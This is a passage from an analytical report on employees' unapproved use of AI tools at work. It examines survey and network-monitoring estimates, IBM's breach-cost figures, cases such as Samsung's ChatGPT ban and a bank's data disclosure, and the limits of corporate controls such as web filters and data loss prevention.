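Andras Cser, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, disagreed with Cisco and said his estimates of shadow IT averaged closer to 30% to 40%. CIO Dive does not say what this is a percentage of. If Cser meant the share of cloud services that IT departments did not know about, his estimate is far below the roughly 93% implied by Cisco's figures. Either estimate would still mean that a lot of software was escaping review.

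Cisco advised companies to find out which cloud services employees were using and then publish a catalogue of approved ones. Other suppliers sold cloud access security brokers, which can also block a service. Neither approach relies on a purchase request to start a review. IT staff could instead discover a tool from its network traffic and ask questions afterwards.

### What happened to shadow systems after discovery

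When companies discover shadow IT, meaning systems that business departments set up without the IT department, they do not usually just ban it. Researchers held 35 interviews, most of them in 2015 and 2016, about 27 such systems in German and Swiss companies, and traced what happened to each one after IT staff or managers learned of it.

| Outcome | Number of systems |
|---|---|
| The company stopped using it and did not replace it | 4 |
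| The company replaced it with another system | 11 |
| The IT department took it over | 4 |
| The business department kept it, with the IT department's knowledge | 8 |

The system survived in 12 of the 27 cases. Those that companies dropped or replaced nearly always had both technical faults and a dependence on a particular person or supplier. A recycling firm, for example, had installed computers in its trucks to plan their routes. It gave up on the system after the technology soon became outdated and the software company developing it then went bankrupt.

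Widely used systems were hard to remove, and only two of the eight with the largest reach ended after they were discovered. A mid-sized bank found that one of its departments had built a system to deliver market data. The IT department took it over because it worked well and many people relied on it. At another bank, the marketing department kept control of its customer database, although IT staff managed to add it to their list of applications.

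IT departments also took over good systems where company policies were strict, while business departments tended to keep them where policies were relaxed. Replacement went more smoothly when the two departments trusted each other. At one IT services firm, an employee had built a planning database whose unreliable data contributed to serious mistakes. The firm involved the employee in creating the replacement and so kept their knowledge of the work.

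The sample is small and probably not typical. It includes only systems that had been discovered and that people were willing to discuss, and for most systems the researchers heard only one person's account.

Even so, the pattern matters for AI because a company that reviews a tool only after many people depend on it can no longer realistically refuse it, and its reviewers can only decide who should manage it. The events that expose a hidden system, such as a reorganisation, a large IT project or a breakdown, can also come years after employees start using it.

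### Where AI differs

The three technologies differed in how much they cost, how long the official alternative took, where the data went and how review returned.

| | Price | Official alternative | Where the data went | How review returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | $2,500 to $5,000 in 1980 | Over six months for a program at one film studio | Floppy disks, in the office or at home | Purchase requests, bulk contracts and network connections |
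| Spreadsheets | Nothing for each new file | The same queue for programmers | Files on personal computers | Audits and financial reporting rules, for some files |
| Cloud services | $6.40 and $89 for two jobs at Eli Lilly | 12 weeks for a cluster at Eli Lilly | The supplier's data centres | Network monitoring and catalogues of approved services |

The waiting times come from one manager and one company, and they mostly measure how long it took to build something. Review took up only part of the 12 weeks at Eli Lilly and perhaps none of the six months at the film studio. Approving an AI tool can take much less time than either, as GitLab's estimates show, but even a quick review feels slow compared with opening a free chatbot account.

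Free AI also leaves less evidence than a personal computer did. A computer ordered as an "electronic typewriter" still produced an invoice, and anyone who walked past the desk could see it. Spreadsheets are a closer precedent because each additional use is also free. Of the three cases, companies seem to have restored the least checking for spreadsheets, mostly for files that affected their accounts or, at a bank like JPMorgan, its risk models. This supports the claim that review is hardest to restore when there is no purchase, although spreadsheets are also unusually numerous and easy to copy, which would make them hard to check even if people had to pay for each one.

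An auditor can open a ten-year-old spreadsheet, read its formulas and correct any mistakes. If an employee pastes a chatbot's answer into a report, there is no formula to read, and the conversation that produced the answer may be in a personal account that the employer can't open.

A bigger difference is where the data goes. An employee who copied customer records to a floppy disk in 1982 usually kept them in the building or took them home. With most AI tools, as with cloud services, the records go to a supplier as soon as the employee uses them, and reviewing the tool later cannot undo that. A model that runs on the employee's laptop is an exception, because the records stay on the machine as they did with early personal computers.

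Data processing staff may have had their best chance to recover some control when users needed a connection, because the most useful data was on machines the staff ran. Employees who paste text into a chatbot already have the text, so they don't need anyone's help. AI agents are more like Laudon's networked computers, because they usually need access to company systems, and the staff who run those systems can ask what the access is for.

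Personal computers became a large expense as they spread, so a company that wanted thousands of them had a good reason to negotiate centrally. Spending on AI that firms pay for by the token can grow in the same way, but free accounts cost the firm nothing even if every employee has one.

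## How many employees use AI without approval

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 estimate that between a fifth and two-thirds of employees use AI without approval. A well-known study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gives a figure above 90%, but that is a share of companies, not of employees. Network records imply that a much smaller share of the workforce, roughly 7%, used AI without approval in late 2025. They also suggest that most people with an approved account do not also use a personal one, at least where their employer can see.

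### The main surveys

The University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) is by far the largest survey. It covered more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, starting in November 2024 (University of Melbourne, *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*). More than 32,000 of them were workers (Melbourne Business School, *Media and Events*). Canale and Soulis report that 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies.

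Three companies have sponsored newer surveys. HRD's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls* and Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* both describe the results of a survey of staff at large organisations by the computer maker Lenovo. IT Brief's *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (2026) covers a survey by the security company BlackFog. *Shadow AI Is Happening Within Your Organization* (Janke, 2026) presents a survey for PagerDuty, which sells IT operations software.

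Project NANDA, the group behind the MIT study, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations, surveyed 153 senior leaders and reviewed more than 300 public AI projects (Lichtenberg, 2025, *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*).

| Sponsor | Date | Who answered | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Melbourne and KPMG | From November 2024 | Over 32,000 workers in 47 countries | Employees who used AI in ways that contravene policies | 44% |
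| MIT Project NANDA | Published 2025 | 52 organisations and 153 senior leaders | Companies whose workers regularly use personal AI tools for work | Over 90% |
| Lenovo | December 2025 and January 2026 | 6,000 full-time employees in 12 countries, at organisations with at least 1,000 staff | Workers who use AI outside the IT department's oversight | One-fifth to one-third |
| BlackFog | Published January 2026 | 2,000 employees in the UK and US, at companies with more than 500 staff | Employees who use AI tools their employer has not approved | 49% |
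| PagerDuty | April 2026 | 1,250 office professionals outside IT in four countries, at companies with revenue of at least $500 million | People who have used AI at work while believing that policy did not permit it | 66% |

### Why the answers differ

The percentages have different bases. Canale and Soulis report that in the Melbourne survey, 58% of employees regularly used AI for work and 70% used free public tools. The 70% must be a share of AI users, because it is larger than the 58%. If the 44% who broke policy are also a share of AI users, they make up about 26% of all employees.

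The group that PagerDuty's 66% refers to is also unclear. Janke describes the figure once as a share of office professionals and once as a share of workers who have used AI. If the second description is right and, for example, 85% of the sample had used AI, the figure would be 56% of the whole sample.

Unapproved AI use is also different from forbidden AI use. An employee whose firm has no AI policy can use ChatGPT every day without approval and without breaking any rule. That person belongs in BlackFog's total but not in Melbourne's or PagerDuty's. Melbourne's total should, however, include people who misuse an approved tool, for instance by giving it customer records against the rules.

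These definitions can't fully explain the differences between the surveys. If an employee believes that company policy forbids a tool, the company presumably hasn't approved it, so PagerDuty's figure should be lower than BlackFog's, but it is 17 percentage points higher. PagerDuty's total may include people who broke the rules once, while BlackFog seems to have asked about current use. PagerDuty also surveyed only office professionals, and included Australia and Japan.

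Some cases are hard to classify under any definition. In BlackFog's survey, 34% of respondents used the free version of a tool that their company had approved. If the company approved only the business version, these people are also using unapproved AI. Counting them would put BlackFog's total between 49% and 83%, depending on how many of them it already includes.

Lenovo may have inferred its range of "one-fifth to one-third" from answers about tools and training, rather than from a question about IT oversight. HRD reports that 22% of AI users had no AI tools from their employer and 31% had no training, which closely matches the range. If so, the estimate is weak, because employees without training can still use approved tools, and those who have an approved tool can also use others.

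Most of the sponsors benefit from high figures. BlackFog sells software that stops data leaving a company, and Janke's article advises executives to move staff onto "proven platforms that offer governance and automation at scale". This gives a company a reason to ask broad questions and publicise the most alarming answers, though it doesn't make the figures wrong. Some answers probably understate use, since employees who hide their AI use from a manager may not admit it in a survey either.

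High rates of unapproved AI use should be compared with how often employees went around IT before they had a free chatbot. Canale and Soulis cite a Gartner prediction, reported in the press, whose starting figure is that 41% of employees acquired, changed or created technology outside the IT department's view in 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, so the practice was already common.

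### Counting companies instead of workers

VentureBeat's *MIT report misunderstood* quotes the MIT study as reporting that 40% of companies had bought an official subscription to a language model, while workers "from over 90% of the companies we surveyed" regularly used personal AI tools for work. The second figure counts companies rather than workers, so it could include a company with only one regular user.

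The share of companies where at least one worker uses a personal AI account is a poor measure of how many workers do. If 5% of workers use one, and each decides independently, the chance that a 50-person company has at least one user is 1 − 0.95^50, or 92%.

| Share of workers with a personal account | 10-person firm | 50-person firm | 500-person firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 99% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | Almost 100% |
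| 20% | 89% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

If users were spread randomly across firms, only 4.5% of workers would need to use personal accounts for 90% of 50-person firms to have at least one user. For 500-person firms, less than 0.5% would be enough. Colleagues tend to copy each other, so users probably cluster in some firms, and the real share would have to be somewhat higher.

The MIT researchers also wrote that "almost every single person" used a language model in some form for work. This claim is about individuals, but "in some form" includes approved tools, and interviews with representatives of 52 organisations are weak evidence of what clerks or nurses do.

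It is more useful to compare the 90% of companies whose staff used personal tools with the 40% that had an official subscription. If both figures cover the same set of companies, at least half of them had no official subscription but had staff using personal tools. Some of those companies may have been happy with this, so the comparison isn't an exact measure of unapproved use.

### What network records show

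Netskope, a cloud security company, can tell personal accounts from organisation-managed ones because its customers' web traffic passes through its software. According to its 2026 *Cloud and Threat Report*, the share of AI users who used personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% between October 2024 and October 2025, while the share who used organisation-managed accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share who used both rose from 4% to 9%.

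The starting figure matches a 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 people, which Canale and Soulis cite, in which 78% of AI users brought their own tools to work. That was probably about right for 2024, but Netskope's records suggest it was badly out of date by late 2025.

The share of AI users on personal accounts fell, but the number of people using those accounts still rose. Netskope found that the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled, and that about 15% of an organisation's users now use AI apps each month. The table applies these averages to a hypothetical organisation with 2,000 employees.

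| | October 2024 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI users | 100 | 300 |
| Personal account only | 74 | 114 |
| Both kinds of account | 4 | 27 |
| Organisation's account only | 21 | 159 |
| Anyone using a personal account | 78 | 141 |

(The first column is one person short because Netskope rounds its percentages.)

The number of people on personal accounts grew by about 80%, from 3.9% of the workforce to 7%. For the number to stay at 78 while total use tripled, the share of users on personal accounts would have had to fall to 26%. These figures are rough because they are products of averages from organisations that may differ greatly.

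Netskope's records are the best available test of whether staff give up free tools once they have an approved one. Personal accounts with free plans were available all year, yet the share of AI users on personal accounts fell by 31 percentage points as firms supplied an alternative. In the imagined organisation, the number of people using only the approved account grew by 138, while the number using only a personal account grew by 40. This suggests that poor or missing official tools explain unapproved use better than price does. But unreviewed tools still gained users, and their low price made that easy.

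The overlap between personal and approved account use grew mainly because many more people had approved accounts. Among those people, the share who also used a personal account hardly changed, going from 16% to 15%. Netskope instead interprets the growing overlap as a sign that approved tools still lack some convenience or features.

These records don't prove that approved accounts caused the fall. Many of Netskope's customers block some AI apps, and an employee blocked on an office laptop can open the same chatbot on a phone, which Netskope usually doesn't monitor. Netskope's customers pay for monitoring, so they probably control AI more tightly than most firms. Some employers allow personal accounts, so using one isn't always unapproved.

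Surveys find far more AI use, approved or not, than Netskope does. In BlackFog's survey, 86% of employees used AI for work at least weekly, while Netskope found that 15% used it each month. BlackFog's figure may be too high because it surveyed large companies in two rich countries, and people with no interest in AI may be less likely to respond. Netskope's is probably too low because it misses phones and probably many AI features inside other software. The true share of employees using unapproved AI therefore probably lies between Netskope's 7% and BlackFog's 49%.

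Netskope's later figures are higher. Its 2026 report on Europe found that 64% of users interact directly with AI applications and 95% use applications with AI features, according to Digiworld's *Always-on AI puts European data governance under pressure*. Either AI use has grown very quickly, which would make the 7% estimate out of date, or Netskope measured it differently in the two reports.

Employees seem to use a small number of well-known products. The average organisation used eight generative AI apps in October 2025, up from six a year earlier, even though the number of such apps that Netskope tracks grew from 317 to more than 1,600. Staff used ChatGPT at 77% of organisations, Google Gemini at 69% and Microsoft 365 Copilot at 52%. Cisco had earlier counted more than a thousand cloud services per large enterprise. A reviewer looking for the chatbots staff use therefore has a much shorter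 list to check, although home-made scripts and agents would not be on it.

### What employees put into these tools

The surveys suggest that employees often share sensitive information with AI tools. PagerDuty's survey found that 43% of workers had entered work correspondence into public AI tools, 34% had entered customer data, and 31% had entered financial information or confidential documents. At companies with fewer than 1,500 employees, 40% of workers had entered customer data, compared with 27% at larger companies.

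In BlackFog's survey, a third of employees had shared research or data sets through unapproved tools. More than a quarter had shared information about staff, such as payroll or performance records, and 23% had shared financial statements or sales data.

BlackFog also found that 51% of employees had connected AI tools to other work systems without IT's approval, slightly more than the 49% who used unapproved tools. If both figures are shares of all respondents, at least a few people must have connected an approved tool to another system without IT's approval.

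Netskope counts detected violations instead of surveying people. In the average organisation, 3% of AI users broke a data policy each month, causing 223 incidents. In the worst quarter of organisations, the averages were 13% and 2,100 incidents. Source code accounted for 42% of violations, regulated data such as health records for 32%, and intellectual property for 16%.

Netskope's 3% is a monthly average, while the surveys' one-third appears to count everyone who has ever used AI without approval, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. If a random 3% of users broke the rules each month, about 31% would have done so at least once in a year. If the same people broke the rules every month, the yearly figure would stay near 3%. The monthly average cannot show which case is closer to the truth.

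Detected violations doubled over the year, while prompts (messages sent to an AI app) rose sixfold, from 3,000 a month to 18,000. Detected violations per prompt therefore fell by two-thirds. Newer users may ask more harmless questions, or firms may be missing more violations. Netskope favours the second explanation, because half of organisations have no enforceable data rules for AI apps and so detect very little.

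### Who does it and who hides it

Senior managers appear more willing than junior staff to take risks with AI. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and top executives and 66% of directors and senior vice presidents believed speed matters more than privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff and 38% of junior executives.

These answers describe attitudes, so they do not show that executives use unapproved tools more often. An executive may also have the authority to approve a tool, which makes it harder to distinguish unapproved use from informal approval.

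PagerDuty's survey found that 81% of respondents believed their company applied its AI rules differently to leadership, including 78% of senior leaders and 85% of middle managers and more junior staff. If people see executives ignoring a rule, they have less reason to follow it.

Among people who use AI for their jobs, 89% first adopted it outside work. Professionals around 1980 similarly bought computers for a hobby and then took them to the office. At work, 67% of regular AI users had brought in several personal tools, compared with 47% of occasional users. A ban would therefore affect a firm's most enthusiastic AI users most.

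In PagerDuty's survey, rule-breaking was somewhat more common at companies with 1,500 or more employees, at 72%. Larger companies may have more rules to break and slower approval. Their employees were also more likely to say they would rather tell no one about their AI use than risk a refusal (46%, compared with 39% of all respondents).

Other surveys found even more concealment. In the Melbourne survey, 61% of employees avoided revealing when they had used AI. In Microsoft and LinkedIn's 2024 study, 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

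But only some employees who hide their AI use are avoiding a review of the software. An employee who lets a manager think they wrote a memo themselves is hiding AI use even if the IT department approved the tool that drafted it. A third of employees who use AI for work tasks told PagerDuty they would hide it to avoid scrutiny from managers, and 30% said they would because of restrictive policies or fear of what colleagues would think. Another 29% were unsure whether they were allowed to use it, and 29% would not hide it at all.

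Janke also reports that 48% of employees who used AI outside company policy faced formal consequences, such as a warning, and that 53% received informal feedback. If the first figure is right, the chance of getting caught is far higher than the 5% assumed in the earlier example. A 48% chance of a $1,000 penalty would have an expected cost of $480, which is more than the $300 cost of waiting, so the employee would do better to ask for approval.

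Yet two-thirds of respondents had gone ahead. The penalties may be less severe than losing $1,000, or people may badly underestimate the risk. Some may also have described what they expected to happen. Janke's comparison with Japan, where a worker "seeking to engage in this behavior" is more likely to meet resistance from colleagues, sounds more like the result of a hypothetical question than a record of punishments.

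### The reasons employees give, and whether price is one

In PagerDuty's survey, employees' most common reason for starting to use AI at work was that they saw clear opportunities for efficiency (45%). Another 43% cited growing acceptance of AI in the workplace, while 40% cited a change of role and 40% cited their employer's introduction of AI tools.

BlackFog asked more directly about breaking the rules. Sixty percent of its respondents agreed that unapproved tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines, and 21% thought their employer would "turn a blind eye" if the work was done on time. Sixty-three percent thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company provided no approved option.

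In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users had no AI tools from their employer, and 23% doubted that their employer's AI always gave reliable information. According to Lichtenberg, the MIT study found that employees preferred consumer products because these were flexible, fitted their work and were easy to start using.

None of these published lists of reasons includes price, which appears only in descriptions of the tools people use. In the Melbourne survey, 70% of AI users used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Of BlackFog's respondents who used unapproved tools, 58% relied on free versions.

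The other 42% of that group, about a fifth of everyone BlackFog surveyed, apparently used paid versions or did not know. So employees can adopt a tool without review even if it isn't free, as the spending-limit model predicts.

The Law Gazette reports that a corporate lawyer interviewed for the MIT study preferred a $20-a-month consumer AI product to the $50,000 contract analysis tool her organisation had installed. The low price helps explain how she could get the consumer product, because very few employees could buy a $50,000 tool on their own. It can't be why she preferred it, because her organisation had already paid for the other tool, which would have cost her nothing extra to use.

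Employees did not mention price in the surveys, but this is weak evidence against the claim that falling prices led to less review, because they were explaining why they wanted AI, not why nobody checked it. People also rarely mention that something is free when it has always been free. It would be better to ask employees what they would do if their unapproved tool cost $50 or $500 a month, and whose approval they would need to buy it.

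### IBM's $670,000

The most widely quoted figure for the harm from unapproved AI comes from IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025). Breaches cost organisations with a high level of shadow AI an average of $4.74 million, which was $670,000 more than the $4.07 million average for those with a low level or none.

The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, collected the data for IBM through 3,470 interviews at 600 organisations that had suffered a breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Interviewers asked about the costs of detecting the breach, notifying people, responding afterwards and losing business. The study covered only breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. The costs are partly estimates by the people interviewed, not totals from company accounts.

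The $670,000 is the difference in average breach cost between organisations with more and less unapproved AI use, but most of the breaches may have had nothing to do with unapproved AI. The group with more use averaged $4.74 million and the other group $4.07 million. The average across the whole sample was $4.44 million, so about 55% of organisations must have been in the group with more use. Only 20% of organisations reported a security incident involving unapproved AI, so many in that group must have had an expensive breach that did not involve the AI tools their staff were using.

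The difference is much smaller when incidents involving shadow AI are compared with the overall average. They cost $4.63 million on average, about $190,000 more. IBM suggests that they cost more because they took longer to find and contain, but they took only six days longer, 247 against 241. They also exposed customers' personal information more often, in 65% of cases compared with 53% of all breaches.

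IBM separately compared each of 30 factors with the average breach cost. Shadow AI, or AI used without approval, was associated with an extra $200,321 and the adoption of AI tools in general with an extra $193,511, a difference of only $6,810.

Other problems were associated with larger differences in breach costs than shadow AI was. Organisations with a serious shortage of security skills paid $5.22 million per breach, while those with little or no shortage paid $3.65 million, a difference of $1.57 million. An understaffed security team would probably be worse at noticing unapproved AI and containing a breach, so the organisation would have more shadow AI and higher breach costs even if neither caused the other.

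The cost differences IBM reports can't all be separate effects. Those for the skills shortage, shadow AI, supply chain breaches ($800,000) and complicated security systems ($740,000) add up to $3.78 million, or 85% of the cost of an average breach, and IBM measured 26 other factors as well. The same troubled organisations are probably contributing to several of these differences at once.

Organisations may also have put themselves in the wrong group. Only 37% had policies for managing AI, and 34% of those regularly checked for unapproved AI, so only about 13% of the sample had a policy and made regular checks. Many that reported little or no shadow AI may never have looked for it. If they had about as much of it as everyone else, this mistake would make the measured difference smaller than the real one.

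The latest edition of IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), which covers 602 organisations that had breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, shows a large increase in reported incidents. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026) and Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) both give the same shadow AI figures from IBM's report.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
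|---|---|---|
| Average cost of a breach | $4.44 million | $4.99 million |
| Organisations reporting a shadow AI incident | 20% | 43% |
| Average cost with a shadow AI incident | $4.63 million | $5.39 million |
| Implied average for all other breaches | $4.39 million | $4.69 million |

The last row is a rough calculation from the other three. It implies that the cost difference between breaches with and without a shadow AI incident grew from about $240,000 to about $700,000. The second figure is close to the widely cited $670,000 only by coincidence, because the two figures compare different groups.

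The rise from 20% to 43% may overstate any increase in the danger of unapproved AI, because total AI use was growing fast and security staff may have become more likely to recognise an incident as shadow AI. IBM also recruits different organisations each year, so the two figures do not track a fixed group of firms.

IBM acknowledges most of these limits in its description of the method. The sample was not random, so margins of error do not apply, and IBM can't determine how far factors it left out might explain the results. It also thinks the sample leans towards organisations with well-developed security programmes. Because every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, the study can't show whether unapproved AI makes a breach more likely.

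## Bans, blocking and detection

Employers can forbid unapproved AI, block it, or look for signs of it on their networks and laptops. These controls don't depend on a purchase request, so they can cover a free chatbot as well as an expensive one. But they also have gaps, and the best-known leak of company data to a chatbot involved a tool the employer had allowed.

### Samsung's ban and what replaced it

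Samsung Electronics lifted a ban on ChatGPT in early 2023. Within 20 days, staff in its semiconductor division leaked company data to the chatbot three times, according to Fox Business' *Samsung employees reportedly leaked sensitive info on ChatGPT by accident*, which credits a South Korean news outlet.

According to CIO Dive, one Samsung employee used ChatGPT to try to fix faulty source code from a program that downloads measurement data. Another asked it to improve code for identifying defective equipment. A third turned a recording of a company meeting into text and asked it for minutes. At the time, OpenAI could use what people typed into ChatGPT to train its models, so Samsung's code might in principle have appeared in answers to people outside the company.

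Samsung first limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, or about 170 words of English. The limit would have stopped the meeting transcript and most long programs, but not a short, valuable piece of code or a list of 85 American Social Security numbers. Like a spending limit, a size limit is easy to enforce but only loosely related to risk.

At the start of May, Samsung banned staff from using programs like ChatGPT for work. A memo warned them that they could be dismissed for breaking security policies (Gordon, 2023, *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*). Samsung later described the ban as temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

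Canale and Soulis use Samsung as an example of the risks of shadow AI, but its engineers were using ChatGPT with the company's permission, and Samsung had already changed its mind about the tool once. The case is therefore poor evidence that low prices let organisations adopt AI without review. It suggests instead that approving a tool achieves little unless staff also know what they may put into it.

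Samsung restricted outside AI for about three years in its Device Experience division, which makes consumer products. In April and May 2026 it tested Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude with 2,500 employees, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Introduces External Generative AI In-House to "Strengthen Global Competitiveness"*. From June 12 it allowed the division's staff to use all three, according to The Korea Times' *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (2026). Samsung also kept its in-house AI, Gauss, because it connects to internal systems.

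Reports conflict on when the semiconductor division, where the leaks happened, would get outside AI services. The Korea Times wrote on June 11 that the division had not yet set a date, while TechBriefly (2026) reported that its staff already used Claude and gained ChatGPT on June 12. OpenAI's *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026), published on June 21, announced access to ChatGPT Enterprise and the Codex coding tool for all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all Device Experience employees worldwide.

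This reversal does not prove that the ban failed. The product had also changed. Samsung now has a business version with access management and security controls, and OpenAI does not train on business customers' conversations by default. Samsung said it lifted the ban because it wanted staff to have a choice of tools and to adopt AI faster. Neither reason shows how many employees obeyed the ban while it lasted.

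### The Community Bank disclosure

On May 5, 2026, Community Bank in Pennsylvania learned that someone had put customer information, including names, Social Security numbers and dates of birth, into an unauthorised AI application. Its parent company, CB Financial Services, reported the incident to the American securities regulator in a *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

CB Financial Services decided on May 7 that the incident was material, meaning important enough for investors to know about, because of the volume and sensitivity of the data. The company had four business days, until May 13, to report it and filed on May 11. It wrote that the incident had not disrupted the bank's operations and that it expected no material effect on its finances.

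The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) describes this as the first such filing to result from unauthorised use of an AI tool. The possible costs to the bank are unrelated to the tool's price. It had to notify customers and regulators, and several plaintiffs' law firms announced investigations.

The filing does not name the application, give the number of customers or explain how the upload happened. Tearsheet, a banking trade publication, reports in *Why banks can’t policy their way out of shadow AI* that an employee uploaded the file while preparing a presentation. The employee used a personal account and device, although the bank already provided an approved AI tool. The bank says it reached the AI vendor before a model could train on the data (Pape, 2026, *A bank breaks its silence on its shadow-AI breach*).

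Corey Gross, an executive at the banking technology company Q2 Holdings, told Tearsheet that employees bypass approved tools because the tools aren't good enough. That may be true here, but none of these accounts includes the employee's own explanation. Habit is another possibility, as it was for some of the Australian staff who kept using ChatGPT.

Price may explain how the employee could use another tool without asking, but it can't easily explain why they avoided the approved one. The same is true of the lawyer who preferred a $20-a-month consumer product. It is unclear from the reports whether the employee's personal account was free.

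Bello and Hastings report in *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) that the bank later blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Wilson Sonsini advises companies to restrict or monitor consumer AI on their networks. But if the employee was on a personal device outside the bank's network, blocking sites on that network would not have stopped the upload. Tighter access to data might have stopped it, because the file had to leave the bank's systems to reach the device.

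### Harms that inspecting outgoing data does not prevent

Software can search outgoing text for Social Security numbers because they have a recognisable format. Other harms from AI have no such pattern, or come from the AI's answer rather than from anything the employee sent.

In Mata v. Avianca (2023), a lawyer filed a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up, and the court imposed sanctions. Bello and Hastings point out that data loss prevention software would not have caught this, because nothing sensitive left the firm. Finding the error required someone to look up the cases. An unreviewed brief, like an unreviewed spreadsheet, can contain errors that a second person might have caught.

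United States v. Heppner (2026) concerned confidentiality. Bradley Heppner, a defendant in a securities-fraud case, used Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers. FBI agents found 31 of the resulting documents on devices they seized from a Dallas mansion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege’s Fragility in AI Era* (2026).

Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that attorney-client privilege, which keeps confidential talks between clients and lawyers out of court, did not protect the documents. He ruled that the work-product doctrine, which covers material prepared for a lawsuit, did not protect them either. According to the law firm McGuireWoods (2026), the court found that the documents weren't confidential partly because of Anthropic's privacy policy. Heppner could not make them privileged by giving them to his lawyers afterwards.

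Heppner was acting for himself and broke no employer's rule, so his case is not an example of shadow AI, but an employee could create similar documents by asking a chatbot about a dispute with a supplier. Data loss prevention software might recognise a paragraph copied from a confidential contract. It would be far less likely to recognise the employee's own description of the dispute, which could look like any other business writing.

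The law is not settled. Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco* reports that in Warner v. Gilbarco, a federal court in Michigan held that a self-represented plaintiff did not lose work-product protection by using AI, because AI platforms are "tools, not persons". Using an approved tool might not solve the problem. McGuireWoods thinks courts may treat a secure business service differently when a lawyer directs its use, but notes that the Heppner opinion did not address that situation. Bloomberg Government's article argues that that opinion's reasoning extends to some business services that let people without legal training ask legal questions.

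### What happens when an employee pastes text into a chatbot

Suppose an employee using a company laptop on the office network pastes 40 customers' names and Social Security numbers from a spreadsheet into a free chatbot. Three kinds of software could intervene, whatever the chatbot's price.

The first check is a web filter, which acts before the employee pastes anything. When the browser connects to the chatbot, the filter compares the site's address with a list and blocks or allows the connection. The connection is encrypted, so a filter that checks only addresses can't distinguish a list of customers from a request for a recipe. It may also miss a new chatbot that isn't on the list yet. If the company has approved the business version of a chatbot, and the consumer version uses the same address, blocking that address would stop the approved use as well.

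A cloud access security broker, which sits between staff and online services, can apply more detailed rules, such as allowing one AI service and blocking another. Some can also distinguish personal accounts from company ones, as Netskope's records show, so a company could block the free account and keep the business version. Bello and Hastings add that a broker can stop content labelled confidential from reaching an outside AI tool. But the broker must be able to read the traffic, and rows copied from a labelled spreadsheet may not carry the label.

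Data loss prevention software examines the text itself. If it runs on the laptop, it can check pasted text before the browser encrypts it. The software then records the event, asks the employee to justify the paste, or blocks it. Forty Social Security numbers in one message should be easy to spot. A description of an unannounced product is much harder to detect because it may contain no distinctive number or phrase.

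| Control | What it checks | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Web filter | The site's address | The text of the message, unless it also decrypts traffic |
| Cloud access security broker | The service, and sometimes the account and content | Services whose traffic does not pass through it |
| Data loss prevention | Text leaving laptops, email systems or the network | Secrets with no recognisable pattern, and mistakes in the answer |

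If the same employee used a personal phone on a mobile connection, all three would normally miss it.

False alarms are a further problem, because most messages to chatbots are harmless. Netskope found that the average organisation sent 18,000 prompts a month. If, hypothetically, 1% of these contained customer data, and a data loss prevention rule caught 90% of those but also flagged 2% of the harmless ones, it would raise about 356 false alarms a month and 162 correct ones.

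| | Prompts | Flagged | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With customer data | 180 | 162 | 18 |
| Harmless | 17,820 | 356 | – |

More than two-thirds of the 518 alerts would be false. If the company blocked every flagged message, it would interrupt harmless work 356 times a month. If it only recorded them, 162 messages with customer data would reach the chatbot before anyone reviewed them. Asking employees to confirm before sending is a compromise that might work well for those who forgot the rule but badly for those who have decided to ignore it.

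### A model that gives bans a low score

Bello and Hastings conclude from their model that bans leave a company's risk close to baseline. Canale and Soulis cite this as a finding that prohibition alone does not solve shadow AI. The finding is weaker than it sounds because the result follows from how the model defines a ban.

The model describes five levels of control over employees' personal AI accounts. At each level, it counts how many of seven types of security software the company uses. The share in use is

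T = types in use / 7.

The seven tools include web filters, cloud access security brokers and data loss prevention software. The others find where sensitive data is stored, check the settings of online services, and limit what each employee can access.

The model then estimates a gap, G, which is the share of protection in existing AI risk frameworks that a company can't enforce. Frameworks such as the one from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology assume that the organisation controls the AI. Bello and Hastings assume that only a quarter of their protection is enforceable when the account belongs to an employee. This gives a starting gap, G₀, of about 0.77. Security software reduces it as follows:

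G = G₀ × (1 − 0.9 × T).

The results for each level are:

| Level | Types of software in use | T | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prohibition | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 2. Awareness | 1 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| 3. Guardrails | 3 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 4. Integrated | 6 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| 5. Optimised | 7 | 1 | 0.08 |

At the first level the company has a written ban and no security software, so T is zero and G equals G₀. Bello and Hastings define G₀ as the gap at this level, so the baseline already includes the ban, and the model has no separate level for a company without a ban. A company that threatened to dismiss staff for using ChatGPT would get the same G as one that encouraged them to use it, if neither had security software.

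The model's overall score, on a scale from 1 to 5, has the same problem. It is

1 + 4 × (0.4R + 0.3C + 0.3T)

where R is the average reduction in three modelled risks and C is 1 − G. Without software, R and T are both zero and C is 0.23, so the score is about 1.3 whatever the ban does to employees' behaviour.

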